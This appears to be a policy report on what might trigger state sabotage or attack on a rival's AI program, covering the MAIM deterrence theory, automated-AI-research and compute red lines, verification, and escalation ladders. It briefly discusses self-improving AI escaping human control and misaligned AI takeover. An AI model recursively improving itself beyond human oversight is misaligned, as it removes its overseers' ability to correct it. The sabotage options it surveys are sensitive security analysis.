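# What Would Trigger a Preemptive Attack on a Rival's AI Project

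## What a trigger is and why this one is hard to define

A preemptive attack on a rival's AI project would be an attempt by one state to halt or damage another state's AI work before that work produced a dangerous lead. Strategists discuss the possibility mostly with the United States and China in mind, and much of their disagreement is about evidence. Suppose an intelligence service tells its government that a laboratory in a rival country has handed most of its research to AI systems, which now design and train the next systems with little human help. The government's leaders have to decide whether the report shows that the systems are improving fast. If they are, the rival may soon be able to disable the government's weapons or cripple its economy, and waiting could be fatal. If progress is slow, the main effect of the automation is to lower the laboratory's salary costs.

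Evidence that AI does most of a rival's research may prove little, because most is not all, and AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes. Intelligence reports are also sometimes wrong. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a case, uncovered by CNN, in which an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model in the spring of 2026 to write a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The report was misleading, but the US military hurried to prepare a forcible interception. A boarding party could have opened the ship's hold, but an AI laboratory has no equivalent, and inspectors with full access to its computers might still disagree about what they had found.

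### The basic terms

In this report, the leading state is the country ahead in AI, and the trailing state is a rival that fears the consequences of that lead. These are usually the United States and China. But Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia may have more reason to attack than China has, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

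The trailing state fears a disabling advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder neutralise a rival's military, economy or AI program without unacceptable losses. Many authors instead use the term "decisive strategic advantage", which *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. But a rival would not need that much power to alarm a government, because the ability to disable its missiles once would be enough.

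Scholars disagree about whether AI could ever provide such an advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at the research organisation RAND, lists four things that enthusiasts expect from advanced AI: attacks that other states cannot withstand, defences that would stop even a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. James Fearon, in the same volume, doubts that any of this would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed opponent, since the opponent could respond with decoys, isolated computer networks and other ways of delivering its nuclear weapons. Fearon may well be right, but Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about the technology, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

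A disabling advantage also depends on how two countries compare, which makes it hard to detect. Delaney notes that reaching some level of AI a week before a rival would not bring supremacy, because the size of the gap matters. A small lead might grow into a large one if better AI helps its owner build even better AI. So the trailing state has to judge how far ahead the leader is and how quickly the gap is growing, and it cannot learn both from any single event inside the leader's laboratories.

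Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI, and it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Neither has an agreed test. Rendall and colleagues set AGI at the level of the most competent humans on most tasks. Mueller also requires that it can improve itself autonomously, and the RAND volume lets each contributor choose a definition. A government that promised to attack when its rival reached AGI would leave everyone, including itself, unsure when that point had come. Even Hendrycks and Khoja, who favour threats of sabotage against dangerous AI projects, call AGI a "vacuous" threshold in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

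A trigger is the event or evidence that leads a state to attack. A red line is a limit that a state announces or implies, threatening to respond if another state crosses it. The two can differ, because a government may keep its real trigger secret or publicly draw a red line that it would never enforce.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known theory of such attacks comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, directs the Center for AI Safety, and he wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from making one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine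 of mutual assured destruction. Their ladder of responses begins with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattack and physical attack on data centres to wider hostilities. Delaney separates the claim that states will behave this way from the claim that a world in which they do is the safest one available; a reader can accept the first without accepting the second.

MAIM's trigger is harder to define than that of nuclear mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation and so is triggered by the enemy's attack. MAIM, as Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge, works by acting first, so a state has to decide, in advance or under pressure, which of its rival's activities would justify sabotage.

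### Preemptive and preventive attack

Military writers distinguish between preemptive and preventive attacks, and *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, defines both. A state attacks preemptively when it believes that the enemy is about to attack and that striking first will be better than striking second. It attacks preventively when the danger is further off but it would rather fight sooner than later, usually because it expects the balance of power to shift against it.

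Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, at the start of the Six-Day War, is the standard example of preemption and arguably the only unambiguous case in the century before the study appeared. Preventive wars are more common. In 1914 German leaders thought that a major war was coming anyway and that Russia's industrial growth would soon put victory out of reach, but they overestimated that growth. Their mistake illustrates how the two kinds of attack require different evidence. A government considering preemption has to assess forces that already exist, and its hardest problem is judging whether the enemy means to use them, whereas prevention requires forecasting forces that do not exist yet.

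By these definitions, an attack on an AI project would normally be preventive, since a laboratory training a model is not about to launch an attack. Specialists on war mostly treat it that way. Mueller identifies preventive attack as the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race, and Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, base their analysis on the same category.

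Common usage is looser. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "preventive sabotage" in their abstract but later write of preemptive attack. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "AI preemption" against projects that rivals perceive as imminent threats, and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear development, which is clearly prevention under the RAND definitions. Some of this looseness has political origins. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 expanded "preemption" to cover attacks on threats that had not fully formed, and the label is obviously appealing because international law treats preemption far more leniently than prevention.

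There is also a better reason for blurring the line between preemptive and preventive attack. The RAND study describes cases in which a danger is distant but the chance to stop it is about to disappear. Israel saw the Iraqi reactor at Osirak that way before bombing it in 1981, and American leaders faced a similar choice over Soviet missiles in Cuba. AI might create an acute version of this situation. If a project could go from automated research to a disabling advantage within months, the trailing state's last chance to interfere might come long before the leader had built a weapon or formed any plan to use one. RAND's umbrella term, "anticipatory attack," covers both preemption and prevention and suits such cases well. "Preemptive" has nonetheless become the usual word in the AI debate, so readers should check which of the two a writer means.

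### Why AI progress offers no launch to detect

A missile launch happens at a particular moment. It gives off heat that satellites can detect, a military carries it out, and the missile has no civilian use. AI progress has none of these features to the same degree.

One difficulty is that AI development is continuous. Delaney notes that, unlike a nuclear strike, which is a discrete event, it has no definite point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack. A leading state could also exploit this by salami slicing, adding compute and enlarging its training runs in steps too small to justify a response on their own. Michael Mazarr of RAND (in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*) expects superintelligence to arrive through "a thousand incremental steps", and unevenly, with some fields advancing long before others. On that view, a rival might have superhuman programmers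 but ordinary military planners, and the trailing state would have to work out whether the combination threatened it.

Nobody has a good unit for measuring AI progress. Planes and missiles can be counted, as Rendall and colleagues remark, but assessments of AI capability are imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments looking at the same systems could reach opposite conclusions about who was ahead.

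AI is a general-purpose technology, which makes it hard to tell what a rival intends to do with it. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, compare AI with nuclear technology, which has a narrow range of uses and needs observable infrastructure. They argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. For example, a model that finds flaws in a bank's software can also find them in an air-defence network.

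A trigger is also hard to define because private companies make many of the key decisions about AI development in the United States. A company might automate its research to beat a commercial competitor, without the American government's instruction and perhaps without its full knowledge. Analysts in Beijing would then have to guess what the government intended to do with a system it had not ordered. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether Washington could effectively control such a system. He judges that China's AI sector is under firmer central direction, so an American analyst would face a somewhat different problem.

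All this gives a trailing state reasons to hold back. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They make an exception for a rival on the verge of a decisive advantage, and think war especially likely if it were "evident" that the rival's leading AIs were improving themselves in a rapid, self-reinforcing cycle. The risk of war would then depend heavily on what could make such a cycle evident to the trailing state.

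### Three candidates and four tests

Three kinds of event are most often discussed as possible triggers. One is fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design and train their successors without human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "intelligence recursion" and single it out because they think it is the most likely way for a modest lead to become an overwhelming one. The laboratory in the opening example is close to full automation, since AI does most of its research, but has not reached it.

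Another possible trigger is a declared superintelligence project, in which a government announces that it means to build such a system or gathers its companies and scientists into a national program to do so. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A declaration would provide the evidence of intent that a private laboratory's activity lacks, though a government can announce a goal it has no prospect of reaching.

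The remaining candidate is a sudden expansion of compute, such as a rush of new data centres or an unusually large purchase of chips. It would come before automated research and involve large physical objects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier data centres as too big and too hot to put underground easily.

Any of these, to be of use as a trigger, would have to pass four tests.

- It comes early enough. The state needs warning time, the interval between the first readable sign of a disabling advantage and the point after which an attack would come too late.
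- An outsider can see it, whether through spies, satellites or the rival's own disclosures.
- It is hard to mistake for something harmless. A poor trigger leads to false alarms, in which a state acts on a threat that was not there, or to missed warnings, in which it fails to act on one that was.
- Other governments would accept it as grounds for action. Allies and neutral countries will judge the attacker, partly by legal standards of imminence that an AI project may not meet.

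A missile launch does well on the last three and poorly on the first, because a long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour. Among the AI candidates, a data centre under construction may give a year or more of notice, but it could be meant for almost anything. Automated research is much closer to the danger, but it takes place inside a company's computers, where a rival can't easily see it.

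The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on red lines for autonomous research. One complained that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk that prompted it. A limit on chips is easy to state but only loosely connected to whether a rival is about to pull decisively ahead. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to the real worry but hard to measure. Mazarr concludes that there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate a good deal of vagueness, and that a huge fleet of AIs building the next generation on its own would be clear enough.

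## The case for treating fully automated AI research as the trigger

Of the three candidate triggers, fully automated AI research is the one that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would use threats of sabotage to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja defended this choice in September 2025 against critics who thought the line was too blurred or came too late to be useful. Their case depends partly on how automated research could affect the balance of power, and partly on the claim that a state can deter a rival from an activity without specifying exactly where that activity begins.

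### How a small lead could become a large one

Critics of MAIM, among them Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, point out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes a disabling advantage look unlikely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the gap could grow very quickly once one side automates its research.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader is six months ahead and automation makes its research ten times faster. The trailing state needs six months to reach the point at which the leader automated, and in that time the leader makes progress that would previously have taken five years. If the trailing state then automates too and works equally fast, it will still be six months behind, but that gap will now represent five years of progress at the old rate. If it cannot automate, it will fall behind by another nine years of progress at the old rate every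 year.

The result depends on the assumed speed. If automation merely doubles the pace of research, the same calculation gives a gap of one year, which would worry a rival but probably not disable it. AI researchers disagree about which case is more likely. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on 25 interviews. Eleven researchers raised compute as a possible limit, since an AI scientist would still have to wait for experiments to run. Sixteen expressed some technical doubt about explosive growth, although only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

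Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong. Most of the leading companies plan to automate their research, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement which reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

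Hendrycks and Khoja treat fully automated AI research as the trigger, rather than the appearance of a particular weapon such as a working missile defence. They think the main advantage of superintelligence would be the ability to develop and field a series of new weapons faster than anyone else. If a trailing state waited for the first weapon to appear, its rival might already have several more on the way. They hold this position even though they and their critics disagree on whether automated research would take weeks or years to produce superintelligence.

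All this assumes that the trailing state believes the theory. A Chinese professor told Field and colleagues in 2025 that people in China did not think an intelligence explosion was possible, and that Chinese companies mostly wanted to make money from applications. Delaney also notes that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share that doubt, they could see no reason to act even if they learned that an American company had automated its research. Hendrycks and Khoja expect Chinese analysts to be as alert as American ones, and the professor's remark is now more than a year old, but neither point establishes what China's leaders think.

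### Why allies might also be alarmed

Automated research could also go badly for the country that starts it. When AI systems have broad freedom to design their successors and people check little of the work, a flaw in one generation may pass unnoticed into the next. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that no state might be able to control the resulting systems, and that even the leader's allies would have good reason to be gravely concerned.

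The risk of losing control of an AI weakens one of the few reassurances a leading state can offer. Washington might sincerely promise never to use superintelligence against China, but the promise would mean little if Washington could not control the system. Delaney observes that a takeover by a misaligned AI would be no better for China than American dominance. Allies that would trust the United States with a new bomber have a similar reason to worry. Even governments that don't object to American power could therefore support a red line at fully automated AI research.

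By late 2026 some of this alarm was public, usually expressed as concern about recursive self-improvement, a broader term for AI that helps make better AI. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported the British prime minister's fear that it could remove humans from the loop. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026), the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank, backed a similar appeal by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk. The President of the Republic of Finland (2026) published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, whose 22 signatories included the leaders of Canada, Germany and Australia.

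These statements are better evidence of alarm than of support for an attack. The Finnish text does not mention automated research, and its proposals are safety testing, shared incident reports and an international institution. The British prime minister wants an international agreement. None of the statements endorses sabotage, and an ally that feared an American laboratory's work might still treat a Chinese strike on that laboratory as an attack on the alliance.

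Hendrycks and Khoja expect greater vigilance about superintelligence and more acceptance of efforts to disrupt it, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also suggest that a bid for dominance could count as an act of war, which is a separate legal question. Vigilance has grown. Martin writes in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that by September 2026, incidents and warnings from researchers had moved self-improving AI to the centre of public debate. There is much less sign that governments have become more willing to accept sabotage.

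### Why the line is at an activity and not at AGI

Deterrence works only if the rival knows roughly what to avoid. AGI, which Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss as a threshold, is a level of ability that a company might reach without noticing or deny having reached for years. Managers could hardly tell their engineers to stop just short of it. By contrast, a company chooses whether to automate its research or have human researchers keep selecting the experiments and approving the next training run, and a government could order it to keep humans in those roles.

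Drawing the line at one activity also helps answer an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND. They argue that a country threatened with the loss of its AI program has little reason to give in, because halting the program would be about as bad for it as having it destroyed. Hendrycks and Khoja want to attach the threat to especially risky methods, so that the rival turns to safer ones. Under such a threat, an American company could keep selling its products and training new models with human researchers in charge. It would progress more slowly, perhaps much more slowly, but it would still have a business and a research program that it could lose by crossing the line.

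It is still hard to tell when AI research has become fully automated. The researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed mostly expected AI to speed up human researchers, then take over parts of projects under human direction, and finally run whole cycles of research alone. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at the last step, but a laboratory could approach it gradually by having people review fewer and fewer decisions. Field and colleagues quote a declaration by international scientists in Beijing that no AI system should "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval", but a company could satisfy that wording by having one manager approve everything. Delaney's objection that AI development is continuous therefore applies to this line as well.

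### Whether deterrence needs an exact line

Hendrycks and Khoja accept an imprecise red line because they see deterrence as shaping another state's sense of the risks it runs. A precise red line is one way to do that, but a state can also leave its intentions deliberately unclear, or keep explaining them as events unfold. A company that sees a one-in-five chance of losing a data centre worth billions may well give up a small gain in speed. The same odds would less obviously restrain a government that thought it was months away from permanent dominance.

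Their first example is the American power grid. US generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No cyberattack has taken down the grid, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. This is some evidence that vague threats can work, though rivals may have held back for other reasons, such as fear of conventional retaliation. The case differs from AI in two ways. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how much damage would bring a nuclear response. With automated research, the threatening state may not know whether any has taken place. And a country gives up very little by leaving another's grid alone, whereas a company that declines to automate its research may lose to a competitor that does.

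Hendrycks and Khoja also compare red lines to legal standards. Laws often require people to act "reasonably" without listing what that involves, and people still adjust their behaviour. Tax law is one of the few areas that avoids such terms, and they consider it particularly fragile. A looser standard does help against salami slicing. A rival can go right up to an exact limit, perhaps by keeping a token human in the laboratory, while a looser standard lets the threatening state consider what the rival is really doing. But "reasonable" constrains people because courts interpret it, and lawyers can use past judgments to predict what a court will decide. The United States and China have no court whose reading of "automated" both would accept and no earlier cases to go by, so each would judge the other's laboratories for itself.

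Delaney offers an example closer to military practice. Nobody has specified what a Russian jet or drone would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew that its incursions would always go unpunished. This seems a fair account of partial deterrence. But the incursions do happen, so the vague line leaves room for probing. Probing is fairly safe in the air because radar can track an aircraft and its pilot can turn back. A laboratory that tested the line by automating a little more each month would be harder to track. If it went too far, its government could order a halt, but the laboratory would keep the systems it had already built.

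Continuing talks are supposed to make up for these weaknesses. Hendrycks and Khoja's most practical suggestion is to begin with an ambiguous line and let governments clarify, over repeated meetings, how they would respond to particular developments. Officials could ask whether an AI that chooses its own experiments is acceptable if people approve each training run, and they could revise the answer as the technology changed. They would have to start almost from nothing. When the Institute for Security and Technology launched a research project on self-improving AI, it noted that experts have not agreed which signs of self-improvement should lead even to closer monitoring. Clarity also has drawbacks, because a government that explains exactly what would provoke it may reveal what its spies can see, and will show the rival how far it can safely go.

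Talks between governments may also fail to reach everyone who matters. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), MAIM works only if the key people already believe in it, and, as in nuclear security, someone is always left uninformed. In the United States, that person could be a research director at a private company who has never heard of the threat and sees automation as a way to save money.

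### Escalation as a way of showing where the line lies

A state can also show where its red line is by acting. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend escalating interventions to show a rival that the state is increasingly uncomfortable and willing to go further. The trailing state might begin by demanding information about a project. If the leader refused, the trailing state could spoil a training run with a cyberattack, then decide whether to do something more damaging based on whether the leader stopped, negotiated or carried on. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that when all other communication has failed, the early attacks themselves signal that the rival has crossed a line.

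According to Delaney, a Chinese attack would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, such as secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's grid connection. More extreme steps, such as assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear attacks, would be much less likely. Starting small would leave time to negotiate. If the American government had heard many Chinese "final warnings" and assumed this one was also a bluff, a small attack could persuade it otherwise.

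A covert attack may communicate nothing, however. Suppose hired criminals cut a cable and a data centre loses a week of work. If the police treat it as theft, the company will repair the cable and carry on without knowing that it has offended Beijing. A corrupted training run could look like an ordinary software fault. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on anyone identifying the attacker, and they are right that sabotage causes delay whoever commits it. A general expectation of sabotage might also discourage some projects. But to learn where China's line lies, the Americans would have to know that China was responsible and which of the company's many activities had provoked it. They might easily blame Russia, which has its own reasons to attack. China could explain itself privately, but would then lose much of the benefit of acting covertly.

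The opposite danger is that the leader recognises an attack and reads too much into it. Delaney warns that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it may look more escalatory than the attacker intended. In the first hours, officials might not know whether the attacker was trying to stop an AI experiment or to blind them before a wider war. Missiles would make the confusion much worse, because China does not appear able to launch a long-range missile strike on the United States that the Americans would know was non-nuclear. An attempt to destroy one data centre with a conventional warhead could therefore look like the start of a nuclear attack.

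It is hard to find a step between these extremes that is both noticeable and safe. Cyberattacks are so common that one more may not stand out, while physical strikes on civilian AI projects go far beyond what states now accept. A series of attacks on the same kind of project, each followed by a private explanation, might still convey the message.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that a rival's reaction would reveal its intentions. If it hardened its data centres and rejected demands for talks and transparency, other states would have "ample confirmation" that it was belligerent. The refusals might be informative, but the hardening would be much weaker evidence, because almost any company will improve its security after a cyberattack, even one that only runs a chatbot.

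Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down after that. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that the theory correctly describes what states will do. The estimates are one analyst's judgement, and he treats the three steps as largely independent, but the result is this low even though he finds the strategic logic fairly strong.

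### Telling dangerous projects from ordinary services

The same chips can run a customer service chatbot or a fleet of automated AI researchers. A state that threatened to attack automated research would need to tell the two uses apart, both to avoid attacking a harmless business and to convince a rival that harmless businesses were safe. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want rival projects to stay visible to one another, and they want formal verification to gradually add to what each side learns by spying.

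Only the spying is readily available now. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, so a capable intelligence service can already get much of the laboratories' information. They want states to avoid tightening security in ways that could look like a drastic escalation, and Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter of MAIM might favour. Most companies would find this hard to accept, because a rival could use the same weaknesses to observe a project and to steal its models.

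Location verification, one of the proposed checks, would confirm where advanced chips are. This would help a government find undeclared data centres, but it could not show whether the chips in a declared one were being used to serve customers or to design the next AI.

Inspectors might observe the activity more directly, by checking who chooses a laboratory's experiments and how much of its computing power goes to research that no person directs. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that AI could assist them. An AI inspector could read far more code and records than a human team, and in principle it could protect the company's secrets by reporting only whether the laboratory had broken an agreed rule. But both governments would have to trust the inspector and the computers it ran on. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says it would be an unprecedented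 technical and diplomatic challenge to create a computing system that every country would trust to verify weapons, and an AI inspector would face much the same difficulty.

Progress towards inspections in 2026 consisted mainly of proposals. The leaders who signed the Finnish president's call asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could enable verification and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds. The United States and China were not among the original signatories. Brakel reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems, but these inspectors would do little to reassure Beijing unless it could see and believe their findings. He also urged governments to invest more in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees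 stated that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI.

Five of the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues clearly preferred transparency measures to any red line. The most common suggestions included mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research and more outside knowledge of the models they use internally. Such reports could be useful well before anyone agreed on what to forbid. Hendrycks and Khoja want both visibility and threats, because they doubt that wary rivals would accept a halt without some way to detect and stop violations. Critics call this circular, since it relies on cooperation between states that distrust each other enough to threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threats would give states a reason to cooperate. Even if they are right, the threats would have to come first,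 and until states cooperated, a state enforcing the red line would depend almost entirely on its spies.

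## The case for an earlier trigger based on chips and computing power

A state that relied on its spies might discover automated research too late to stop it. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, raised this objection in April 2025, a month after Hendrycks and his co-authors published their theory. In *Refining MAIM*, he agrees with them that governments will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but he would set the red line earlier, at the chips and data centres that AI development needs.

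Abecassis wrote the essay in his own name, not for MIRI as a whole, though he shares its general outlook. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty, catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods. People who believe this will sacrifice much more to prevent it than a government that mainly fears losing a contest for power.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

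Abecassis takes his test from the general study of deterrence, including earlier work by Mazarr. He lists seven conditions for success:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the line.
3. It can communicate the line clearly.
4. The rival believes that the state is able to carry out its threat.
5. The rival believes that the state is willing to do so.
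6. The threatened harm outweighs the rival's likely gains.
7. The rival's leaders respond to costs and benefits.

He finds fault with MAIM on most of these, but regards its red lines as the main problem.

For a trigger to be useful, a rival must cross it before it can do what other states fear. Fully automated research may well come before a disabling advantage, but Abecassis thinks it comes so shortly before that a state could hardly react any later. A company may use AI to write software without alarming anyone, and the same systems might then produce a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, perhaps without any new buildings or chips. Abecassis calls this an extremely short "breakout" distance, using a term from nuclear policy for the gap between permitted activity and a bomb. A state would have to watch its rival more closely, and respond more quickly, than seems practical.

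Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. The two sides' estimates of this period are now fairly close. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also write of "months or a few years". But months could still be too short. Suppose six months pass between automation and a disabling advantage. If spies need two months to notice and leaders take another month to believe them, three months remain for the whole escalation ladder, and the attacker has to pause after each step to let the rival respond.

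A state could gain time by setting the trigger slightly earlier, at the creation of systems able to automate research. Abecassis doubts that anyone could monitor this. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be even at a narrow task, such as finding software flaws. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they do not fully foresee. A foreign intelligence service would therefore have to estimate, from outside, abilities that the developers do not yet know about.

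Such a line would also be hard to communicate, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to be better at programming has probably made it better at AI research too, even if it didn't mean to. The line would therefore have to cover much ordinary development, although MAIM is meant to leave safe AI work alone. The speedup that AI gives to researchers also rises smoothly, which invites salami slicing.

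Abecassis illustrates his framework with the American effort to deter China from invading Taiwan. A large invasion would be obvious to everyone, as would a blackout of the American power grid.

### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone. Abecassis calls this circular. Suppose China threatens to sabotage any American laboratory that automates its research, and demands inspections to check. If the Americans refuse, China has to decide whether to carry out its threat, but without inspectors it cannot tell whether any laboratory has automated its research. American officials who understand this have little reason to let the inspectors in.

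China could escape the circle by treating the refusal itself as the offence and attacking targets it can see, such as ordinary data centres or sites that have nothing to do with AI, until the Americans gave way. Abecassis considers this option unprecedented. States have reason to resist blackmail, and nobody could trust inspections won by force without checking them very carefully.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even if automated research proves too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, transparency measures could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that their line comes too late, but it does not answer the circularity objection, because they assume the inspections are already in place and Abecassis is asking how a state would get them.

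Their better answer is that deterrence can begin with the spying that states already do. A company that thought Chinese intelligence had an even chance of catching it might prefer inspectors to the risk of sabotage. But patchy intelligence also causes false alarms, and a laboratory that expects an attack whether or not it automates gains nothing by holding back. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, conclude that mutual threats of sabotage stay stable only if states can see a good deal of each other's projects. Security would have to be strong enough to stop non-state groups from stealing the models, yet weak enough for rival governments to look in and interfere. That range is narrow, and companies would be choosing their security for other reasons.

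### Moving the line to chips and data centres

Abecassis would rather deter advanced AI development altogether. He suggests drawing red lines at making advanced chips, or at concentrating compute in the data centres that frontier AI requires. His essay opens with a precedent, a 2023 article in *TIME* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky wanted governments to agree to shut down the largest computing clusters, track every AI chip sold, and cap the compute anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that countries in the agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The trigger would be a large cluster of chips outside the agreement, and an attacker would not need to know what the chips had been computing.

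Chip fabrication is in some ways the easiest part of the industry to watch. Scher and colleagues note in their full draft treaty, released in November 2025, that the Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors. A single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory. A country would find it very hard to copy this supply chain in secret. But a threat against advanced chip-making would affect Taiwan first, and China claims Taiwan as its own territory. Few governments would believe China if it attacked a chip factory there and said it was acting against superintelligence.

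Abecassis's essay gives no figures. The draft treaty does, although its drafters call them guesses. It describes a coalition led by the United States and China and measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Under the treaty, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model, or more than 10²³ to train an existing model further. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

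Owners would also have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 in total in 2025) in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips, and monitors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

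Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the training limit if their chips ran at half their maximum speed. They also judge how easily others could find a cluster of each size. The entry for the smallest cluster reflects an admission in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

| Cluster size, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Ease of finding it |
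|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably not reliable |

The clusters that are easiest to find also leave the least time to react. A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could pass the limit in an afternoon and finish a run a hundred times larger in 12 days. Inspectors in the building might catch this, but a government watching by satellite would see no change.

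Scher and colleagues' proposal therefore has a milder form of the weakness Abecassis found in MAIM, a short distance between permitted use and danger. They acknowledge that breakout might be too quick while AI chips still exist. They estimate that if states dismantled the chips and the supply chain, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. But they would keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. A limit on how companies use chips might therefore give only weeks of warning, rather than the years that a ban on the chips would give.

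### Enforcing an early line

Under the draft treaty, members would assume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. A government would therefore not have to prove what its rival intended, which is usually the hardest part of the case for an attack. A member with credible evidence of a violation could respond with cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes on AI hardware, normally after trying sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Members could also use these measures against countries that had never signed.

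The drafters avoid the circularity objection by having states accept inspections before anyone threatens them. That requires political will, which Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist. Even with a treaty in force, inspecting a suspected secret site would need the consensus of an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other would learn something from the refusal but would then have to rely on its own intelligence.

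Abecassis has since described the arrangement as a defensive military coalition. Researchers at MIRI argue that members that controlled advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could detect and deter projects in countries that didn't join. This is convincing when the United States and China are jointly watching a third country, which would struggle to get enough chips, but such control helps much less when they suspect each other.

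### What an early line would catch

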